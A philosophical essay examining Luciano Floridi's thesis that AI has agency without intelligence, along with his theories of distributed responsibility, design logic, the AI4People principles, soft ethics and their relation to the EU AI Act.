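In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, an editorial from about three months after ChatGPT's release, Floridi (2023) states the thesis in Latin as *agere sine intelligere*, acting without understanding. He argues that language models do not think, reason or understand. They work statistically on the formal structure of texts to do what people do by grasping the meaning. For example, when he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it missed the obvious answer. He still finds the popular comparison to parrots inadequate, because the models combine what they have learned in new ways.

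In the editorial, Floridi cites the 2004 paper and still treats adaptability as important. He writes that a sea wave makes a difference to the world but cannot learn to make a better difference. A language model can "learn", and he mentions that OpenAI had improved ChatGPT through reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards.

Floridi then proposed renaming AI. The introduction to Syndicate's symposium on his 2023 book reports his view that "artificial agency" would be more accurate than "artificial intelligence", and the phrase became part of the subtitle of *La differenza fondamentale* (2025). In the preface to the Spanish edition, *Esto no es inteligencia*, Floridi (2026) predicts that people will soon use "AI" as they now use "HP" (horsepower), a term they apply to engines without expecting them to resemble horses.

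The comparison does not quite support him. An engine and a horse deliver the same physical quantity, measured in the same unit, and differ only in how they produce it. Someone who believes that machines are intelligent could say the same about intelligence.

In the book, Floridi also tries to explain why people so readily see intelligence in machines. He describes a feedback loop in which people talk about machines as if they were minds, while scientists describe minds as if they were computers. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that people are mistaken to see intelligence in machines.

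By September 2026 Floridi's emphasis had moved from learning to success. In ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, an interview for a foundation of Italian scholars in North America, he says that the "fundamental difference" of the title is between acting and understanding. He argues that machines have always worked mindlessly but can now do tasks that used to need a mind. As an example, he says his phone plays chess far better than he does but understands no more than his grandmother's coffee pot.

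A chess program on a phone does not usually learn from its games. One that doesn't learn fails the adaptability test even at the user's level, so it is not an agent by the 2004 criteria. In the interview, "agency" seems to mean little more than the ability to complete a task successfully. That meaning is usable, and it makes the claim that AI has agency almost impossible to deny. But Floridi and Sanders defined a different concept, so their careful definition supports the later thesis less than the citations suggest.

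### The argument and its premises

Floridi does not set out the thesis as a formal argument, but one can assemble it from his work:

1. A system is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at a suitable level of abstraction.
2. Some AI systems meet this condition.
3. Understanding requires semantic information.
4. AI systems process data only by its form, without its meaning.
5. Therefore, some AI systems are agents that do not understand.

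The conclusion follows, so any weakness must be in the premises. Some philosophers require more of an agent than Floridi does. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros deny that language models are full agents. Leonard Dung treats agency as having several dimensions, so a system may have a lot of it in one respect and little in another. These dimensions include long-term planning and acting for reasons, which are also part of what most people mean by intelligence. On his view, then, a system with a lot of agency in every respect must have some intelligence. Floridi could answer that his criteria define a simpler notion of agency that is useful for other purposes. But he would then have separated intelligence only from this simpler kind of agency, which is less surprising.

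The premise about semantic information is too strong. Floridi requires semantic information to be true, but people can understand falsehoods. A passenger who reads a wrong departure time understands it, and misses the train as a result. The premise is easy to fix, because the argument needs only the claim that understanding requires meaning.

The claim that AI systems process data without meaning is much harder to defend. It is correct at the engineer's level, where only numbers are visible. But at a similar level, a human brain is cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals, and no meaning is visible there either. When Floridi says that people work with meaning in ways neuroscience has only begun to explore, he is describing people by what their mechanism achieves, while he describes machines by the mechanism itself. His own reply about neuroscience counts against him here, because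 if a view of something's mechanism can't rule out that it is a moral agent, it can't rule out that it understands either.

### Intelligence at a level

Floridi's analysis of the Turing test suggests that intelligence, like agency, depends on the level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders liken the Turing test to a driving test, which society uses instead of defining an acceptable driver. Turing based his test on a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place.

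They describe the game at several levels. The simplest has one observable, whether the interrogator's verdict is right or wrong. Another records which player the interrogator took for which, and a third records the whole sequence of questions and answers. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man, so a full description also has to cover many repetitions of the game.

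Floridi writes that Turing first fixed a level and then stated the conditions for a machine to count as intelligent at that level. He adds that no single definition of intelligence is adequate in every context. A machine that passed the test would therefore be intelligent at Turing's level, just as Menace is an agent at the level of the tournament. "Agency without intelligence" would then be false of that machine at Turing's level, even if it were true at another.

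Floridi could choose a level of description that includes understanding, which Turing's does not. He would then have to say which values that observable can take and how to find its value for a machine, which is what he asks of people who think Turing's test leaves something out. In his reply about intentions, he also refused to rely on mental states that nobody can observe. A theory may leave such states out without denying that they exist. But he goes further and says that language models understand nothing, which a level of description cannot establish by itself.

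### Whether any performance could count against the thesis

In 2023 Floridi supported the thesis by citing failures of language models. In addition to the question about Laura, he cited their trouble with simple mathematics and sometimes with the most trivial inferences. He also noted that ChatGPT no longer gave the wrong answer about Laura. By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and in the ISSNAF interview he listed advanced mathematics among the things they do "without understanding anything whatsoever".

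If trouble with simple mathematics was evidence that the systems did not understand, then proofs of difficult theorems should be evidence that they do. Floridi may reply that the proofs are not evidence of understanding, because the systems still work only on form. But then the earlier mistakes were not evidence against it either, and the thesis depends entirely on the claim about meaning. The thesis could still be true, since an impossibly long list of prepared answers could imitate any conversation, and nobody would say that the list understood it.

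Mathematics is in one respect a favourable case for Floridi, since a program can check a formal proof without grasping what the theorem is about. Finding a proof is a less favourable case, because most of the steps that the rules allow lead nowhere, and a mathematician who picks the useful ones would normally credit an understanding of the problem. *Esto no es inteligencia* also conjectures that generative AI is inherently fallible. Mathematicians are fallible too, so even if the conjecture is correct, it cannot show that machines lack understanding.

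The 2023 editorial contains a better test, though Floridi proposed it for students. He says that people know a topic when they can correct and improve an encyclopedia entry about it, and decide whether anyone should write the entry at all. Current systems can often correct and improve one. In the interview, he reserves for people the decision about whether something is worth producing. But that decision depends on having purposes of one's own, and a person can understand a subject without them. For example, a clerk who writes only what the manager asks for may still understand all of it.

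## From the philosophy to responsibility, principles and law

When an AI system does harm without understanding anything, Floridi thinks people should answer for it. His account of moral agency explains why we cannot blame the machine, but he needed a separate theory to explain how the people around it are responsible. His practical advice about AI draws at least as much on medicine, engineering and law as on his philosophy.

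### Accountability and responsibility

In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi calls an agent "accountable" if it is the source of good or evil, and "responsible" if it is also open to blame or praise. Responsibility requires the right intentional states. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while doing his best to avoid both. He is accountable for these evils but not responsible for them, and Floridi thinks this makes his story a tragedy. Similarly, HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be accountable for its killings if it met the conditions for moral agency, but we could not blame it.

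Floridi suggests that people could still act against an accountable machine by modifying it, cutting it off from the network or deleting it without a backup. He notes that antivirus software already treats infected files in much the same way. These precautions are sensible, but they don't require calling the machine a moral agent, just as a carmaker can recall faulty brakes without calling the brakes one.

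The distinction explains why HAL is not to blame, but it does not show that anyone else is. An engineer who tried to build a safe system and failed is in much the same position as Oedipus. Most of us would ask whether she had been careless, but Floridi's definition mentions only intentional states. He also lists many reasons why a program's behaviour can be impossible to trace to a person. For example, teams write software from ready-made parts of uncertain origin, and programs interact in ways nobody foresees. His solution in the book is to hold the artificial agent itself accountable. An injured person would then know what caused the harm but might find nobody who has to answer for it.

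In *Moral Agency without Responsibility?* (2020), Alexis Fritz and colleagues object to calling machines moral agents. They accept that the behaviour of computers has moral significance, but they want to reserve the term "moral agent" for human beings, because using it for both makes it harder to see what people are responsible for. The dispute is partly about words, since both sides believe that machines cause harm and that people must answer for it. The choice of words still matters, because a company could try to avoid blame by calling its product a moral agent, even though Floridi's theory gives it no excuse.

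"Accountability" is also an awkward word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, philosophers still disagree about what distinguishes moral responsibility from other kinds, and the concept sometimes overlaps with accountability. In discussions of AI policy, "accountability" usually means that someone has to answer for a system. Floridi uses the word this way in his later work on principles, where a program would not count as the accountable party.

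### Responsibility without fault

Floridi fills the gap with a theory of distributed morality, which concerns harmless actions that together cause harm. In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), he explains why an ethics of intentions has trouble with such cases. Alice may intend one thing and Bob another, and their actions together may cause something neither intended.

Suppose the street outside a school is safe with up to 100 cars an hour, and 44 local cars use it each hour. Four companies run navigation apps, and each app sends another 20 cars an hour down the street to save its users a minute. One app alone would bring the total to 64, but all four bring it to 124, which is dangerous. No company intended this, and none could have prevented it by withdrawing alone, because 104 cars an hour would remain.

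Floridi's remedy borrows from the way engineers train neural networks. They work backwards from an error in the output and adjust the connections that contributed to it, a method known as back propagation. Floridi proposes to treat a group of agents in the same way:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Hold every agent in the network equally and fully responsible by default, whatever it intended.
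4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

Being fully responsible for an outcome differs from being responsible for a share of it. The street has 24 cars too many, so if the four companies divided the responsibility, each would have to remove six. That works if all four cooperate. If one refuses, the other three can do their share and the street will still have 106 cars. If each company is responsible for the whole outcome, the three have to remove eight cars each, which brings the total down to 100.

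The example also shows a drawback, since the three careful companies do extra work while the fourth does nothing. Floridi compares this problem to a motorway on which reckless drivers are safe because everyone else is careful. He suggests incentives, social pressure and separate blame for the reckless. He also admits that people might become too cautious to do anything new, and thinks something like insurance could help.

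The legal model is strict liability, under which someone may have to pay for damage without having been at fault. Floridi gives two Dutch cases. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast but not three, and in 1948 the Supreme Court held all three riders in such a row fully responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. A 1931 case concerned a river where up to three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the court held only the fourth responsible, because it would have been much harder for the others to move.

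The cases differ in how easily each party could have corrected the situation. This matters for the street, because the 44 local drivers also belong to the network that caused the danger. Without them there would be only 80 cars. By default, then, a resident driving home is as responsible as a company that runs an app. Floridi allows agents to escape responsibility by showing that they were not involved, but the resident was. He also suggests that responsibility could be proportional to an agent's ability to avoid the outcome, which gives a much more reasonable result. But then most of the proposal's fairness comes from a principle that the Dutch judges applied without any theory of networks.

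Floridi defends holding people responsible for what they did not intend, even though this might seem unfair. He argues that some responsibility really is tragic, and that in other cases people can know the rule in advance. If all the cyclists know that all of them will pay, and know that the others know it too, they will probably keep a third rider from joining. He adds that we already blame ministers and chief executives for mistakes they knew nothing about. He accepts in a footnote that a successful executive can challenge an immoral plan more easily than a young employee can, which is a good reason to treat equal responsibility as only a starting point.

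The theory is harder to reconcile with his view of machines. Floridi assigns responsibility to every node of the network and says that some nodes may be artificial. He also says that an agent that is the source of an outcome is answerable for it, and so open to praise or blame. This removes the distinction under which HAL was accountable but not to blame. He could reply that holding a program responsible only means correcting it, as engineers correct a network. But the warning that deters the cyclists cannot deter a program that understands nothing. Including a program in the network doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility, because each agent is fully responsible. The proposal therefore serves Floridi's purpose if he applies it only to people and their organisations.

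The mechanism does not depend on information ethics, so someone who cares only about human welfare could adopt it unchanged. Floridi says it is neutral about which outcomes are good and could even be used to turn a good outcome into a bad one.

Small actions can also add up to something good. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi describes a British bank card that gave a charity 25 pence for every £100 a customer spent. Spending £100 on groceries is not philanthropy, but between 1994 and 2007 the bank's Oxfam cards raised £3 million. Floridi uses "infraethics" for arrangements that are not good or evil in themselves but make good or evil outcomes easier to bring about. In his view, building better infraethics is a large part of governance.

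### Governance as design

*The Logic of Design as a Conceptual Logic of Information* (Floridi, 2017) contrasts two directions of reasoning. The first is that of scientists, who usually model a system that already exists, such as the solar system, and the second is that of designers, who start with a model, the blueprint, and make a system that fits it. Floridi thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to the first, even though economics, engineering and law help to build the things those fields study. The article became part of *The Logic of Information*.

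The designer's central step is from a set of requirements to a system. Some requirements state what the system should be, and others state what it should do. A refrigerator, for example, should have an insulated compartment that is easy to open, and it should keep the compartment a few degrees above freezing. Floridi writes the step as:

{*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ} ⫤ *S*

He reads the symbol as "sufficientises", meaning that the requirements make the system *S* a sufficient solution, but not necessarily the only one. If the requirements are that something should be a seat and hold one person, a chair, a stool or a pouf will do. If the requirements contradict each other, as they do for a perpetual motion machine, no system will satisfy them.

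The dangerous street is a design problem of this kind. If the requirements are that at most 100 cars an hour use it and that residents can drive home, the council could install a barrier that residents can unlock, charge a toll or negotiate a limit with the companies. Floridi says that choosing among sufficient solutions is a matter of policy. If someone adds the requirement that all 124 drivers can use the street whenever they like, the council has to give something up. This approach is helpful for thinking about regulation because it separates disagreement about what a law should achieve from disagreement about how to achieve it.

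It is less clear that Floridi has found a new logic. He argues that the standard relation of satisfaction does not fit design, because a system does not necessitate its requirements. But in standard logic many different structures can satisfy the same set of sentences, just as many kinds of seat can satisfy the same requirements. His symbol seems to express the same relation in the opposite direction. He gives few rules for deriving one design from another, and the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says the logic is probably "a not yet developed proposal". A reviewer in Information Research points out that the design disciplines have sometimes fitted systems to requirements while ignoring users and their circumstances, occasionally with dangerous results.

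Even good requirements may not be enough to design a society. In *On the Limits of Design*, Mökander (2021) accepts Floridi's approach but describes two constraints on it. The internal constraint is that people may not agree on a blueprint, or may not follow it when each gains by ignoring it. He models this on Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", in which individuals ruin a shared resource because each bears only part of the harm from using it.

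The external constraint comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who distinguished between *taxis*, an order that someone has made, and *cosmos*, one that grows without a plan. Societies are mostly *cosmos*. The knowledge a planner would need is scattered among millions of people, and their reactions to a plan change the conditions it was meant for. Mökander recommends treating design as a continuing process that allows for surprises, but he doesn't conclude that governments should leave AI alone.

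Floridi can accept most of this, because he says that designers often have to return to an earlier stage and try again. If the barrier sends cars down the next street, the council can revise its plan. Trying again is a good answer to Hayek but a weaker one to Hardin, because a council can learn from its mistakes only if people agree on what counts as a mistake, and people who want different streets may not.

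### Five principles and the space beyond the law

Floridi's best-known requirements for AI come from AI4People, a European forum whose scientific committee he chaired. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six existing sets of principles and reduced them to five. Four come from bioethics:

- Beneficence: AI should promote well-being, preserve dignity and sustain the planet.
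- Non-maleficence: it should not cause harm, including through violations of privacy.
- Autonomy: people should keep the power to decide which decisions to delegate.
- Justice: people should share the benefits and not suffer unfair discrimination.

The fifth principle, explicability, is new. It requires that people be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for how it works. It supports the other principles because a patient who cannot learn why a program denied her treatment will find it hard to tell whether the decision was just.

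The five principles do not depend on the philosophy of information. A doctor who had never heard of the infosphere could accept all of them, and their resemblance to medical ethics probably helped them spread. However, they are very general. For example, privacy and accuracy can conflict when a medical system needs more personal data to make a better diagnosis, and the list does not rank them.

Floridi distinguishes hard from soft ethics to explain where such principles apply. According to the essays in Syndicate's symposium, hard ethics in his 2023 book concerns what is right and wrong in general, and people use it to make new laws or challenge bad ones, as opponents of apartheid did. Soft ethics concerns what one should do beyond existing law, without trying to change it. Floridi compares legal compliance to playing by the rules, and soft ethics to playing well enough to win.

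Soft ethics is useful only where the law is already reasonably good. A company that went beyond the requirements of an unjust law without opposing it would deserve little praise. Companies may also present as soft ethics what legislators ought to make compulsory. In the symposium, Alexander Kriebitz and Christoph Lütge argue that ethics matters before and during compliance as well as after it. Floridi agrees, though this was already true of hard ethics as he defined it. In his reply to another critic, Ugo Pagallo, he describes hard ethics as a search for immutable principles and moral absolutes. This confuses the distinction between hard and soft ethics, because one can campaign against a bad law without believing in moral absolutes.

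Soft ethics is partly meant to prevent underuse. *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, a preparatory paper for AI4People, counts the benefits people miss by not using AI as a loss, alongside the risks of overusing or misusing it. In the 2023 book, Floridi attributes underuse to fear, ignorance, misplaced concerns and overreaction. For example, a hospital that rejects a reliable diagnostic tool for such reasons may harm patients without their knowing.

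Pagallo, a legal philosopher, agrees that this matters and estimates that underuse of technology in health care could cost Italy 1 to 2 per cent of its gross domestic product. He puts Italian spending on public health at about 9 per cent of GDP, so the loss would equal roughly 11 to 22 per cent of that spending, which seems very high. He supports the estimate with an American figure of 15 per cent, but that figure comes from a study of the time patients spend on visits to the doctor, not of underused AI.

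Pagallo's criticism of Floridi is more persuasive. Floridi based soft ethics loosely on soft law, the guidelines and recommendations that public bodies issue without the threat of sanctions, but said almost nothing about soft law. Pagallo thinks soft law is indispensable for preventing the underuse of a technology, because a government cannot order people to trust it. He also wants to measure degrees of compliance instead of asking only whether a company has obeyed. In his reply, Floridi welcomes all of this, compares soft law to Aristotle's practical wisdom and calls for studies of whether soft or hard law works better. But he doesn't answer Pagallo's question of how soft law and soft ethics should interact, even though a regulator's guideline has an institution behind it and a company can drop its own ethical commitments whenever they become expensive.

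Floridi worries about AI's risks as well as its underuse. In his reply to Massimo Durante in the same symposium, he warns that AI could help populists by influencing and mobilising people on an unprecedented scale. He also fears that systems which create and enforce rules at the same time will erode the separation between legislators, governments and courts, and he objects that the companies in control answer to markets rather than to the societies they regulate. These dangers come from people who use AI to gain power over others, so they would be serious whether or not the machines understood anything.

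### The principles and the AI Act

Floridi was a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published its ethics guidelines in 2019. Kriebitz and Lütge credit both the group and AI4People with a strong effect on the European approach. The group's four basic principles are respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They are close to Floridi's five but leave out beneficence. From them the group derived seven requirements that are more practical, including human oversight, privacy and transparency.

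Floridi has said that these guidelines became the ethical framework of the European Union's AI Act. The text of the Act partly supports him. Recital 27, in the explanatory preamble, lists all seven requirements and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct, but it calls them non-binding, and the codes are voluntary. The binding articles sort AI systems by risk, ban a few practices and impose duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems. Some of these duties, such as human oversight and good data governance, closely resemble the guidelines. Others owe more to product safety law. Kriebitz and Lütge, writing about the 2021 draft, stress the role of fundamental rights in deciding which uses count as dangerous. It would be fair to call the guidelines one of the Act's ethical sources.

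The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems, which are the part of the Act that most resembles the guidelines, were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them.

### People or all entities

The five principles are mainly about people, while information ethics gives some worth to everything that exists. Mökander notes this tension and says people would have to overcome their bias towards themselves to act as stewards of the infosphere.

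Floridi's method suggests a way to reconcile the two theories. They may describe the same situation at different levels of abstraction, as the taster and the buyer describe the same wine. At a coarse level, everything is an informational entity that others can damage or improve. A finer level adds observables that only some entities have, such as the ability to make choices. "Do no harm" would then be the finer-level version of "do not cause entropy", and autonomy would appear only at the finer level, where there are people to exercise it.

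This works as long as the two levels recommend the same action. But suppose a patient asks a hospital to delete a detailed record of her illness, which nobody else needs. The principle of autonomy supports her, but information ethics counts the destruction of the record as a loss. Floridi's theory of privacy makes the case stranger, because it holds that people are constituted by their information, which would make the record part of her.

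Two descriptions of a wine can both be correct, but the hospital must either delete the record or keep it. Floridi's condition on gradients requires that whatever the finer level permits correspond to something the coarser level permits. If we read "permits" morally, the condition fails here unless the coarser level already gives the patient's wishes more weight than the record.

Information ethics can do this because it ranks responsible agents far above mere records. The two theories can therefore be reconciled by ranking entities rather than by changing the level. But with this ranking, information ethics will add very little wherever people's interests are at stake, because the five principles will usually settle the matter. It could make a difference where no person has anything to gain or lose, for instance if a company could preserve an obsolete AI model at no cost, but AI policy seldom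 has to deal with such cases.
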